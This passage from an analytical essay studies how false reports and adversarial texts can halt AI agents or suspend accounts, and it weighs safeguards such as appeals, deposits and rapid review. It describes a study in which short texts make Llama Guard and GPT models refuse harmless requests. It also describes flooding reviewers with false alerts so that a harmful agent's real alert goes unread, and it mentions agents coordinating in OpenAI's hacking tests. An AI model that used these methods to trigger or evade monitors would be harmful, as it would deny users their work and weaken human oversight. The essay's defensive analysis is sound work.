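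However, an attacker can cancel the whole improvement by sending 60 triggers a day instead of one. A low success rate is good protection only if each attempt requires something hard to get, such as an account with a long record or evidence that takes work to forge. If an hour of downtime costs a business $500, a trigger with a 2% chance of causing a one-hour halt does $10 of damage on average, and a malicious competitor pays nothing to send it through a free web form.

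The estimate can be too high when halts are frequent, because a trigger has no effect on an agent that has already stopped. For example, twenty triggers a day, each with a 20% chance of causing a six-hour halt, would give an estimate of 24 hours of downtime. But if the triggers arrive at random, the agent runs for about six hours between halts and is down only half the time. An attacker who sends triggers only while the agent is running could keep it down for most of the day.

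The estimate also covers only the agent that the attacker targets, so it leaves out any others that stop because they share its credential.

### Short texts that make a safeguard refuse harmless requests

*LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2025; first released in 2024) measures how easily an attacker can cause false positives in AI safeguards. It tests both separate models that check each request, such as Meta's Llama Guard, and chatbots trained to refuse harmful requests.

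The attacker in these tests adds a short text to the template, the fixed wording that an app puts around everything a user types. When the user asks an ordinary question, the app sends it with the added text, and the safeguard rejects it. Zhang and colleagues used software to search for texts that were short and not obviously harmful but would make the safeguard reject as many harmless requests as possible. They then tried the texts on new requests, including general questions, programming tasks, maths problems and reading comprehension.

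A text of about 30 characters, made up of English words, caused Llama Guard 3 to block over 97% of harmless requests. The next table gives the results for texts that could contain any characters.

| Safeguard | What the attacker could see | Harmless requests blocked, text at the end | Harmless requests blocked, text at a random place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | The model's internal parameters | 98.8% | 83.5% |
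| Llama Guard 3 | Only its answers | 85.1% | 51.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | Only its answers | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o | Only its answers | 15.5% | 12.0% |

Access to a model's parameters helps the attacker, and anyone can download Llama Guard's from Meta. But the attack on Llama Guard 3 worked well even without them. Some texts also worked on models they weren't designed for. Texts that the researchers developed on Llama Guard 3 made Llama Guard 2 block 66% of requests, but made GPT-4o block less than 1%.

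Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o resists the attack because it reasons about a request before answering, which is doubtful because GPT-4o isn't usually considered a reasoning model. Comparing it with Llama Guard also mixes two kinds of safeguard, since the attack only has to make Llama Guard label a request unsafe but has to make GPT-4o refuse to answer. Still, GPT-4o was far more robust than GPT-3.5, which the attack also has to make refuse.

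The newest safeguards with published figures in this study, Llama Guard 3 and GPT-4o, date from 2024, so the results don't show how well the safeguards of late 2026 would resist the attack. Newer versions aren't necessarily safer. When the attacker had access to the model's parameters and the attack text was inserted at a random place, the attack blocked 53.5% of requests on the first Llama Guard and 83.5% on the third. Meta may have made the model easier to trigger by making it better at catching harmful requests.

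The attack works only if the text gets into the victim's requests. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could do this by exploiting a software flaw, tricking the user into installing a malicious template or taking over part of a system of agents. They also tried corrupting models through their training data. With 20 planted examples, GPT-3.5 refused 78% of harmless requests that contained an innocent-looking phrase, compared with 12.5% for GPT-4o. This second method requires access to the data or tools that a company uses to customise its model.

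Attackers may be able to reach an agent more easily because it reads web pages, emails and files that strangers wrote. But the main experiments used single requests of up to about 3,000 characters, and the attack was weaker on longer ones. An agent may handle far more text at once, so the 83.5% figure could greatly overstate the risk to it.

The effect on an agent also depends on how its operator counts blocks. Suppose an agent has Claude Code's limits of three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If an attack blocked 83.5% of its actions, and the blocks were independent, the first three actions would all be blocked 58% of the time. If the attack blocked only 12% of actions, any given three in a row would all be blocked about 0.2% of the time, but the agent would still reach 20 blocks after about 170 actions, so a fixed limit per session can allow even a weak attack to succeed.

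Text on a web page can't reach Claude Code's classifier directly, because the classifier doesn't see the results of the agent's commands. The text could still persuade the agent to try something forbidden. The classifier would then be right to block the action, but the user would still lose the work.

### Text that stops agents by design

Some AI developers reserve a fixed test string that makes a model refuse, so programmers can check how their software handles a refusal. Antivirus companies have long used a harmless test file for a similar purpose. Some website owners put text in their pages to turn away or confuse AI agents that might attack or copy the site.

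The text works on any agent that reads it, whatever that agent is doing. Suppose 10,000 agents visit a site each day, ten of them are hostile, and the text stops 80% of all visitors. It will stop eight hostile agents and about 7,990 harmless ones. These aren't mistakes if the site owner wants to keep out every agent, but for an owner who only wants to stop attackers, the text is a very imprecise detector. Its precision will probably get worse, because attackers have a strong reason to filter out the text and ordinary users don't know it is there.

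The harm to an innocent user depends on how much of the task stops. If an agent comparing 30 hotels skips one page, the user may never notice, but if that page ends the whole session, the user loses the entire comparison. The attacker might not need their own website, because many sites let strangers post reviews or comments that agents will read.

Test strings have a fairly simple remedy. A model can obey the string when it comes from the developer running the test and treat it as ordinary text when it appears in a web page or an email. Defensive text has no fixed form, so a model can't recognise it as reliably. If a site owner doesn't want an agent there, the agent should usually leave the site, but it has no reason to abandon the rest of its user's task.

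### The report threshold on ClawHub

ClawHub is a public registry of add-ons for OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people run on their own machines. Most of the add-ons are skills, bundles of files that teach the assistant to do a particular task. The Hacker News (2026) reported in February that Koi Security had audited 2,857 skills and found 341 malicious ones, about 12%. Nearly all of these included instructions to install a supposed prerequisite that was really software for stealing passwords and other data. Anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill.

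OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, responded by adding a way to report skills. According to *ClawHub*, OpenClaw's official documentation, any signed-in user could file a report but had to give a reason. The registry automatically hid any skill with more than three unique reports. Moderators could restore the skill and ban people who abused the feature.

This was a reasonable emergency measure if the reports were independent. With 12% of skills malicious, and users five times as likely to report a malicious skill as a harmless one, four independent reports would make it about 99% likely that a skill was malicious, but four reports from one person trying to get rid of a competitor would prove nothing.

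The rule met at least two of the conditions for a weapon. Outsiders could trigger it, and four accounts cost very little. Each user could have 20 active reports, so those four accounts could hide up to 20 skills at a time. OpenClaw set a minimum account age for publishing but mentioned none for reporting. It isn't clear how long recovery took. In its documentation, OpenClaw promised no review time and invited users to volunteer as moderators.

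The damage would have been narrower than the damage from halting a running agent. OpenClaw copies a skill's files to the user's machine, so an assistant that already had the skill would probably have kept working. The developer would have stopped gaining new users and might have been unable to send updates.

There seems to be no public record of anyone using the rule to hide a harmless skill. This is only weak evidence that nobody did, because a moderator could have restored a hidden skill without announcing it, and few people would have noticed one missing skill among thousands.

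OpenClaw's *ClawHub* still included the threshold in release 2026.5.7 in May, but OpenClaw's *Security + Moderation* from the same month and the November version of its *Moderation and Account Safety* don't mention it. The software may still apply the threshold even if the documentation no longer mentions it. But OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage* says that a signal such as a user report doesn't prove abuse by itself and only helps decide what needs review. Tessl's *ClawHub Moderation*, a copy of the registry's instructions for its staff, also describes staff hiding a skill when they resolve a report about it. These pages suggest that a person now usually decides whether to hide a skill.

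ClawHub has since automated a more severe penalty. Under the November rules, the registry checks daily for signs that a publisher is abusing it. If the signs pass a threshold, the publisher can get an automatic warning. If they are still above the threshold at the first check after the warning's deadline, OpenClaw says the registry may act against the account automatically. The June version, ClawHub's *Moderation and Account Safety*, had no such rule.

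It is unclear whether user reports count towards this threshold. OpenClaw lists them separately from "statistical abuse signals", so they may not. If they do, an attacker could endanger everything a developer has published rather than just one skill. The warning would let the developer object before losing anything, but this would help only if somebody read the objection in time.

According to a copy of ClawHub's *Security + Moderation* from May, a malicious verdict from the registry's malware scanner on a single upload automatically hid all of the publisher's skills. This would be much harder to exploit than a report form, because a stranger can't normally upload files in someone else's name. But a false alarm would do more damage until an administrator lifted the hold.

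### When reviewers run out of time

Human review is the usual protection against false alarms, but an attacker may be able to overwhelm the reviewers. The danger is greatest when an agent pauses automatically if nobody clears an alert in time, as under OpenAI's 30-minute rule. The following is inferred from how such a rule works, not from a known attack.

Suppose a company has four reviewers who each need 15 minutes per alert, so together they can clear 16 an hour. They normally receive six. If someone adds 30 false alerts an hour, the total rises to 36, and 20 of those pass the deadline without review. If each alert concerns a different agent, the company pauses 20 agents an hour, even if the reviewers are right about every alert they open.

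After eight hours, 160 agents are waiting for review. When the flood ends, the reviewers still receive six new alerts an hour, which leaves them time for ten old ones, so clearing the backlog takes another 16 hours.

The attack also becomes more efficient as it grows. At 16 alerts an hour, the reviewers clear every alert and no agent pauses by default. At 32, half of the alerts lead to a pause, and at 160, nine out of ten do. An operator that measured its wrongful pauses on quiet days would badly underestimate this risk.

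If agents can continue when nobody responds to an alert, someone who controls a harmful agent could flood the reviewers with false alerts about other agents and hope that they don't reach the real alert. An operator therefore has to choose between this risk and the risk that a flood of false alerts will stop harmless work.

Pausing is probably the better choice for OpenAI's internal research. Outsiders can hardly reach the work this rule covers, so they would struggle to trigger alerts. The agents themselves could conceivably cause a flood of alerts, since agents in OpenAI's hacking tests did coordinate with each other, but the rule would mostly pause those same agents.

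The same rule would be riskier for agents that serve customers and read public web pages, because far more people could trigger an alert. The operator could reduce the danger by grouping alerts with a common cause. If one web page triggers alerts on 30 agents, a reviewer can examine the page once and clear all 30. Grouping works less well if the attacker uses 30 different pages.

### Why not use a cheaper attack?

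Attackers often have easier ways to cause trouble. Someone who can change the template in a user's app, as the experiments on Llama Guard assume, could usually break the app outright. Zhang and colleagues argue that their attack is harder to notice than a shutdown. That helps the attacker, because users who keep seeing refusals may blame an overcautious safeguard, but it hardly makes up for the difficulty of gaining access to the template.

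The objection is much weaker when the attacker only has to file a report or post some text. An ordinary flood of traffic usually has to continue for as long as the attacker wants the service to stay down, whereas one successful trigger can stop an agent for hours. A trigger can also be aimed more narrowly. The networks in Pakistan and Vietnam could report a single activist's account, whereas a traffic attack would have had to take Facebook offline to silence that person. Nguyen Van Duc and Pham Van Thien allegedly used false copyright notices to get their rivals' pages removed from Google's search results, which a traffic attack on the rivals wouldn't have done.

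Criminals who want money will often prefer to steal from an agent's owner, as the malware on ClawHub did, rather than stop the agent. Competitors, political opponents and extortionists are the most likely to want an agent stopped. A thief might also want to halt a company's security agent before breaking in, and even a short halt could give the thief enough time.

### Is a reversible halt harmless?

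An operator can restore an agent more easily than a person's reputation, which justifies pausing an agent on weaker evidence. But reversing a halt does little good if the same trigger will work the next day. The downtime estimate already assumes that every halt ends, and a target that is restored after six hours but halted again whenever the attacker succeeds can lose 5% of its working time indefinitely. The journalist Zyma Islam recovered her Facebook account, then lost it again after another message from the same profile.

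Some consequences also outlast the halt. When ClawHub bans a user, it hides the user's skills and revokes the API tokens that the user's software needs to access the registry. According to Tessl, lifting the ban restores the skills it hid, but the tokens stay revoked. This makes sense if a thief might have copied the tokens, but an innocent developer has to replace them in every program that used them. The staff tool has a command for remedying automatic bans, which suggests that ClawHub expected to have to correct some.

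A well-timed halt can do all its damage before anyone reverses it. The whistleblower Kigogo lost the use of a Twitter account for twelve days during an election campaign, when the loss mattered much more than it would have afterwards. An agent that bids in an auction or watches for intrusions can be just as vulnerable to a halt of a few minutes.

### The cost of demanding more proof

The most serious objection is that operators who wait for stronger evidence will let harmful agents run longer. The experiments on Llama Guard partly support this objection. Zhang and colleagues tested two existing defences against manipulated requests. One makes small random changes to the request, and the other adds text designed to counteract the attacker's. Both made the attack less successful, but with either in place, Llama Guard caught fewer than 30% of harmful requests and wrongly flagged more than 10%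 of ordinary ones.

ClawHub already misses some malicious add-ons. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five that the registry's scanners hadn't blocked between February and May 2026. Two delivered software that steals data from Macs, and one had an inflated file size to get past the scanners' limits. If ClawHub became more reluctant to act, more add-ons like these would presumably stay up.

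A platform can require stronger proof without requiring more reports. After Unit 42 reported the five skills, OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts behind them. Under the old threshold, four reports with no evidence would have hidden a skill automatically, but a single report from Unit 42 would not have. Requiring evidence that a moderator can check would make reporting harder to abuse and could also speed up the response to real malware.

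When checking takes time, a temporary halt can still be the best choice. Suppose 60 people a day install a skill on ClawHub. If the skill is malicious, every hour it stays up exposes two or three more of them. If it is harmless, hiding it for an hour loses the developer two or three installs, and some of those people will come back later. Hiding it for a week loses up to 420. ClawHub could therefore reasonably hide a skill on fairly weak evidence if a moderator looked at it within an hour, but it would need a much better reason if the review might take a week.

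## Appeals, evidence rules and penalties for false reports

Operators can guard against wrongful suspensions before they act, through how they act, or afterwards. Many of these safeguards also slow the response to real abuse, so a good safeguard must protect both innocent users and victims. Meta didn't protect either group very well in the first ban its Oversight Board reviewed.

### The Oversight Board's first ban case

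In June 2026, the Oversight Board upheld Meta's permanent ban of a man with more than 70,000 Instagram followers. He had posted two images of a journalist with a bullseye over her face, which the Board found were credible threats to shoot her. The Board received more than 750 public comments, largely from people who had lost their own accounts, and it spent much of the decision criticising how Meta bans people.

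Meta acted only after the journalist complained to employees she knew, who had to escalate the case twice. After the first escalation, Meta removed a post that insulted her but left the threats up. The Board pointed out that a user without such contacts would have had no recourse. She needed someone to look at the posts, and since anyone who opened them could see the threat, a demand for better evidence wouldn't explain the delay.

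Meta's earlier penalties had done little to stop the man. It had restricted his account ten times, seven of them for 30 days, but on Instagram these restrictions only block live broadcasts, and he made his threats in ordinary posts. Meta told the Board that it doesn't temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its rules, so the next penalty is a permanent ban. The Board suggested a period in which the user can read but not post.

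The Board also set out five principles for social media companies in general. Users should be able to find out which violations lead to an immediate ban and which lead to smaller penalties first. A banned user should get detailed reasons, including whether software or a government request played a part. Appeals should let users explain themselves in writing, and companies should prioritize difficult cases for human review. Companies should publish separate figures for immediate bans and for bans after repeated strikes, and share information about accounts that credibly threaten serious violence.

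Sharing threat information could spread mistakes if one company copied another's ban, as some domain registries copy blocklists. The Board wants companies to share the target, source and context of a threat, which would at least let the second company check the threat itself.

Separate figures for bans would be useful because Meta's published error rates mostly concern content. SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026) quotes Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, who said in January 2025 that one or two of every ten removals may have been mistakes. Meta later reported that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. Meta says it has reduced its mistakes, but the figures also differ because the first is a share of removals and the second is a share of all content. If Meta removed 0.5% of all content and a tenth of those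 removals were wrong, it would have wrongly removed 0.05% of all content.

The decision doesn't oblige Meta to follow the principles. The Oversight Board treated the case as a pilot and made no formal recommendations, though it expects to make some in later cases. Meta promised to implement the decision when the Board selected the case in January, but the decision upheld the ban, so Meta had nothing to reverse. By early December 2026, Meta seemed not to have responded publicly to the principles. It has, however, referred another ban to the Board.

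### Evidence, reporters and warnings

Requiring evidence that the operator can check protects users against forged and empty complaints. This adds almost no delay when a quick test settles the matter, such as checking a signature made with a leaked key. When the facts are hard to establish, a victim has to wait longer for help. An operator can reduce the harm from that wait by taking a small step, such as blocking new posts, while it checks the rest.

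The evidence also has to be relevant to the penalty. In October 2026, Meta removed accounts belonging to No Kings, a US protest movement against some of President Trump's policies, on the weekend of its planned nationwide demonstrations. According to The National's *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (2026), Meta said its software had reacted mainly to a spike in "reading" behaviour. Unusual reading might suggest that a program is using an account. That could justify slowing the account down or asking for a login code, but it's very weak evidence for removing it.

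The Board said these accounts should have been in cross-check, Meta's programme of extra review for selected accounts, and that this would probably have prevented the error. Nobody has tested that claim, but it's plausible because a reviewer would have had little reason to approve the removal. The drawback is that Meta has to choose which accounts get this review, and a teenager with 20,000 followers is a less obvious candidate than a national protest movement.

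Checking the reporter's record helps against careless and malicious complaints, but a victim reporting for the first time has no record. The Board therefore recommended dedicated channels for journalists and human rights defenders at high risk. The Digital Services Act similarly requires platforms to prioritise notices from expert organisations called "trusted flaggers". These organisations can vouch for someone who is unknown to the platform or afraid to give a name.

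Vouching takes staff time that these groups may not have. SMEX, a digital rights group in Lebanon, received 106 cases of content targeting women in the first half of 2026. It says platforms have become slower to respond to reports of online violence.

Making a report tedious to file is a poor way to keep out false ones. Reporting illegal content to Meta took 11 to 20 clicks, and some prompts urged users to consult a lawyer first, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*. On 30 November 2026, the European Commission made a set of promises by Meta legally binding (*Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Meta now has four months to cut the clicks to two and remove the prompts.

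Long forms mainly deter people with one real threat to report. Shorter forms will also help malicious reporters, but organised groups will probably gain the least. Members of the Pakistani network, for example, already had a browser extension that filled in Facebook's form for them.

A better form might ask the reporter to explain the problem. In *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms*, Shim and Jhaver (2024) asked 2,936 Americans to report posts through one of 54 forms. People who had a text box felt more able to express their objections, and those who saw the platform's rules found the process more transparent. Some also asked for protection against false reports. The experiment measured how people felt about the forms, so it can't show whether a text box makes reports more accurate or easier to check.

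Warning the target before acting can reveal facts that neither the reporter nor the software has. It works best with an established user or business that wants to stay online and can fix the problem. A criminal would use the same warning to move stolen data or set up a new site. An operator that finds a fake bank page on a domain registered last week should act immediately and send the notice at the same time.

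### Penalties for people who file false reports

Article 23 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to stop processing reports, for a reasonable period, from people who frequently file manifestly unfounded ones. The platform must warn them first. It must also consider the number and share of their reports that were unfounded, how serious the misuse was and, where possible, what they intended. The same rule covers people who keep filing unfounded appeals.

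These conditions protect honest people who make mistakes, but they leave room for mass reporting. If 300 people each file one false report against an activist, none of them has done so frequently. A platform can address this only by treating the campaign as a single act, as Meta does in its policy on coordinated reporting.

Article 23 is also narrow, because it refers to the official channel for notices of illegal content, whereas mass reporters often use the ordinary report button to allege that someone broke the platform's own rules. According to the European Commission, 99% of platforms' moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced their own terms. That figure counts decisions rather than reports, but it suggests that much false reporting could fall outside Article 23. Platforms can still punish false reports under their own rules.

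A platform shouldn't assume that every report it rejects was false. The *Transparency Report* (2026) from Appeals Centre Europe, a body independent of the platforms, covers disputes the centre handled between April 2025 and March 2026. The centre reviewed 1,433 cases in which a platform had left up content that someone had reported as hate speech, and it disagreed with the platform in 1,006 of them, or 70%. People presumably appeal when they feel sure they are right, so the rate for all rejected reports is probably much lower. But a platform that automatically penalised people for rejected reports would punish some of the people whose reports were correct in those 1,006 cases.

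Lawsuits can impose a heavier penalty on people who lie deliberately. US copyright law lets a victim claim damages from someone who knowingly sends a false notice. This does little against senders who are anonymous or abroad, as Google found with the two men in Vietnam. It may do more to deter companies such as BrandShield's clients, which have reputations and assets to lose, though they can usually claim an honest mistake.

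### Smaller and shorter penalties

An operator can limit the damage from errors it fails to prevent by using the narrowest measure that stops the alleged harm. The Oversight Board's second ban case is a good test of how narrow that measure should be. The Board's 2 December announcement, *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026), describes an Instagram account whose name contained a racial slur and whose profile picture showed leaders of the Iron Guard, a Romanian fascist movement. After two users reported the account, a human reviewer decided that the picture broke Meta's rules, and Meta disabled the account in February 2026.

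Meta says it would have removed the same photograph if the user had shared it as a post. It treated the profile picture as a sign of the account's purpose, which is reasonable, especially when the name suggests the same purpose. The account had no posts and its owner didn't appeal, so the ban probably destroyed little of value.

The same approach could do much more harm elsewhere. Meta told the Board that it can sometimes disable an account because of a single element, such as the name or cover photo. A thief who took over a ten-year-old account could get it banned by changing one picture. Removing the picture and blocking new posts until the owner confirmed their identity would take the picture down just as quickly and preserve the owner's contacts and messages.

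Suspending an account before terminating it gives the operator time to discover this sort of mistake. The Board recommended a long but temporary suspension for some users who commit a severe violation in mitigating circumstances. It considered a permanent ban proportionate for the man who threatened the journalist because he had ignored repeated warnings. A temporary suspension would have protected her equally well while it lasted, but she would have had to worry about his return.

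Expiry dates on suspensions help people who never appeal. Suppose a platform wrongly suspends 100 accounts and half of the owners don't appeal. Without an expiry date, those 50 people stay locked out. If every suspension ends after 30 days unless a reviewer confirms it, all 50 get their accounts back within a month, provided no reviewer wrongly confirms a suspension.

The 900 real offenders also return unless the platform reviews their cases in time. Expiry therefore does little harm for minor violations, but much more for phishing or threats. Even in serious cases, a deadline can be useful if it forces a person to look at the evidence, as long as the platform has enough staff to meet it.

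### Reasons, human review and repair

EU law gives a suspended user several ways to correct a mistake. The platform must provide a statement of reasons, and the user then has at least six months from the decision to complain to the platform free of charge. The user can also go to an outside dispute body or to court. People can also challenge a platform's refusal to act on their notice of illegal content, according to the European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, so the system is meant to correct false negatives too.

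The duties concerning complaints and dispute bodies apply to online platforms, which store users' material and show it to the public. A domain registrar isn't one, and a company that halts a customer's private AI agent probably isn't either.

Telling users why they were suspended helps innocent ones identify the error and collect evidence against it. Jasmine Ault, a marketing worker in Toronto, lost her Facebook and Instagram accounts in September 2026. SmarterArticles, drawing on Canadian news reports, says that Meta told her only that her Facebook account "doesn't follow our rules". She suspected hacking because she had found strange login attempts, but she didn't know what she had to disprove. Meta hasn't explained the ban, so it's impossible to tell whether the ban was wrong.

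Detailed reasons for a suspension could also help spammers avoid detection. An operator can usually reduce this risk by naming the rule and the offending item without revealing the score or signal that exposed it. This is harder when the signal is the only evidence, as when an account is flagged for unusual behaviour.

Ault's appeal failed within minutes, and Meta told her she couldn't appeal again. She then paid US$14.99 for support through Meta Verified and got a chatbot that closed her case. The Oversight Board objects to appeals that repeat the same automated process with the same information, because the result will be the same. SMEX adds that the reviewer who made a decision shouldn't judge the appeal.

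A different reviewer can catch a careless mistake, but can't fix an error caused by missing context until somebody supplies that context. Meta's commitments to the European Commission should help, because EU users will be able to explain their appeal in a text box and attach up to three files. That won't be enough if reviewers ignore what users send, as Google seems to have done with Mark's police report.

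Getting an account back is worth much less if the operator has deleted its contents. Appeals Centre Europe accepts disputes about suspensions from the previous six months and takes 65 days on average to decide them, so a user who files at the end of that period can wait about eight months from the suspension to the decision. Operators should keep a suspended account's data at least that long. They would have to pay for the storage and restrict access to any illegal files, but they may need the data themselves to show why they suspended the account.

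Compensation would make operators bear more of the harm from their mistakes. The Digital Services Act lets users seek compensation when a platform breaches its duties under the Act, but a platform can follow the correct procedure and still be wrong. A fixed payment for each day of a suspension that is later reversed would be simpler than a lawsuit. But it would give the platform a reason to reject appeals, so an outside body would have to decide them. Some people might also provoke a suspension to collect the money.

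### The record of the outside dispute bodies

National regulators have certified nine outside dispute bodies under the Digital Services Act. Platforms pay most of the bodies' costs and must engage with them in good faith, but don't have to follow their decisions. The table below gives the most recent outcome figures. A case counts as a win for the user if the body disagreed with the platform.

| Source and period | Cases | Users won |
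|---|---|---|
| European Commission, several bodies, first half of 2025 | Closed disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok | 52% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, April 2025 to March 2026 | All 2,907 cases in which it saw the content | 59% |
| Same | Nearly 600 removals of content | 52% |
| Same | More than 2,100 refusals to remove content | 63% |
| Same | Fewer than 150 account suspensions | 35% |

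In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues report that User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded cases in 2025. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, and their co-authors work for a company that sells moderation services. The 84.4% includes cases users won because the platform didn't send the necessary information. In cases with a full legal review, the share was 72.1%.

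Appeals Centre Europe also decides for the user by default if the platform doesn't send the content within 30 days. It made 7,378 of these default decisions, or 72% of its total. Counting them as wins would raise the users' success rate from 59% to 88%, although nobody checked whether those users were right.

Even the cases that the dispute bodies did review are not a random sample of platform decisions. Suppose a platform suspends 10,000 accounts, 200 of them wrongly. If half of the 200 innocent users appeal and only 1% of the 9,800 guilty users do, a dispute body receives 100 justified appeals and 98 unjustified ones. If it decides every case correctly, it overturns about half of the suspensions it reviews, although only 2% of all the suspensions were wrong.

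The bias can also go in the opposite direction if innocent users give up while angry rule-breakers persist. For suspensions, platforms also influence which cases can be reviewed with evidence, because they choose what to send. The Appeals Centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts but saw the relevant content in fewer than 150, or under 3%. If platforms found the content more often in clear-cut cases, the 35% could be well below the rate for the remaining disputes.

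Some of the users who most need outside review can't get it from the Appeals Centre, because it doesn't accept disputes about impersonation, hacked accounts, copyright or child sexual abuse material. These exclusions would have covered Mark's photos, Athenia Rodney's hacked accounts and the copyright complaints against Kigogo. Eder and colleagues report that Hungary's dispute body also rejected cases in which a platform had suspended an account after a hack.

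Winning an appeal doesn't guarantee that the user gets the account back. Figures from User Rights suggest that Meta often doesn't restore content and accounts after a decision is overturned, although the European Commission describes overturned decisions as restoring them. The final result matched User Rights' recommendation in about 90% of its TikTok cases and about 13% of its cases on Meta's platforms. Complainants got what they wanted in 69% of cases at TikTok and less than 7% at Meta.

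These bodies are therefore most useful when the platform cooperates and the user can wait. TikTok told the Appeals Centre that it had carried out a decision in favour of a Romanian user it had suspended for alleged hate speech. An average wait of 65 days would not have helped Kigogo during an election campaign, and it would be far too slow for an AI agent in the middle of a task.

### Applying the safeguards to agents

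An operator that halts AI agents could use five similar safeguards. It could preserve the agent's state (the record of its work so far) and limit a halt to one tool or session. Where outsiders can report agents, it could require signed reports or a deposit that the reporter loses if the report is false, and it could promise a rapid review. There seem to be no published trials of this combination, so the assessments below are inferred from how each measure works.

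| Safeguard | If the threat is real and urgent | If an honest reporter is poor or anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Preserved state | No delay, if the system saves the work continuously | No effect |
| Halt limited to one tool or session | Fails if the agent can do the same harm another way | Helps, because the operator can act on a weaker report |
| Signed report | No delay for a company whose software signs automatically, but some for a passer-by | Excludes people who fear exposure, unless a reviewer also reads unsigned reports |
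| Deposit | Delays the report while someone arranges payment | Excludes people who can't risk the money, unless the operator waives it |
| Rapid review | Works if the agent stays paused until the review | Helps, if the reviewer judges the evidence rather than the sender |

Saving a halted agent's state lets it continue after a false alarm and gives the reviewer a record to examine. This would avoid a problem that dispute bodies have with social networks, which often can't or won't produce the post behind a ban. But if a malicious web page caused the halt, the saved record may still contain the page's text, and the agent could repeat its mistake as soon as it resumes. The operator should remove that text or restart the agent from a point before it read the page, and also needs to check for half-finished payments and orders.

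Limiting the halt works well when the suspected harm depends on one tool. If an agent seems to be making wrong payments, the operator can withdraw its access to the payment system and let it keep answering customers' questions. If an agent is breaking into other systems, it may find another route, so the operator should stop it completely and narrow the halt once the operator understands what happened.

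The limited halt could also expire unless a reviewer extends it. But if reviewers are overwhelmed, a dangerous agent could regain a harmful tool before anyone reviews the case. A safer default would restore harmless functions automatically and keep payments, deletions and access to other systems blocked until a person has completed the review.

**A signed report** carries a digital signature that shows who sent it and that nobody has changed it since. This lets the operator track each sender's accuracy and hold a company responsible for false reports. The signature doesn't show that the report is true, and a thief who steals a respected company's signing key could use that company's good record against a target. A signature should therefore speed up the review or, at most, trigger a short pause of one tool.

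To deter false reports, a deposit only has to exceed what a false report is worth to an attacker. Suppose an hour of downtime costs the target $500 and a competitor gains the same amount. A false report with a 2% chance of causing a one-hour halt is then worth $10, so a slightly larger deposit would make it unprofitable, provided the operator eventually recognises every false report. If the chance is 20% and the halt lasts six hours, the deposit would have to be more than $600.

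An honest reporter who is right nine times out of ten loses an average of $1 per report with a $10 deposit and $60 with a $600 deposit. Few people would pay $60 to warn a stranger about a faulty agent. Deposits are therefore affordable only where false reports already have little effect. They also won't deter a government or political group willing to pay to silence someone.

If an operator does use deposits, it should give forfeited ones to the targets of the false reports. If it kept them, it would earn money by rejecting complaints about its own agents. Reporters should lose their deposits only if their reports were deliberately false or reckless, because honest people can misunderstand what an agent is doing.

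**Rapid review** is the most broadly useful of the five because it shortens both wrongful halts and the wait for people with genuine warnings. It is also expensive, since keeping one reviewer on duty at all hours takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time jobs. False reports can also easily overwhelm a single reviewer. Small operators might have to share a review service or rely on automatic pauses outside working hours.

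The rules about reporters do not help when an attacker triggers the operator's own monitor, for instance by putting text on a web page. Most halts today begin with automatic flags, so operators should give priority to preserving state, keeping halts narrow and reviewing them quickly. Signatures and deposits matter more for public registries such as ClawHub, where strangers can complain about other people's software.

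Someone without money or a public identity needs a free way to send an urgent warning to a reviewer. Suppose an employee sees an agent deleting customer records and fears being fired for reporting it. The employee could anonymously send the time of the deletions and the name of the affected database. The operator could check these details against its own logs within minutes, then block the agent from deleting anything, without learning who sent the report.
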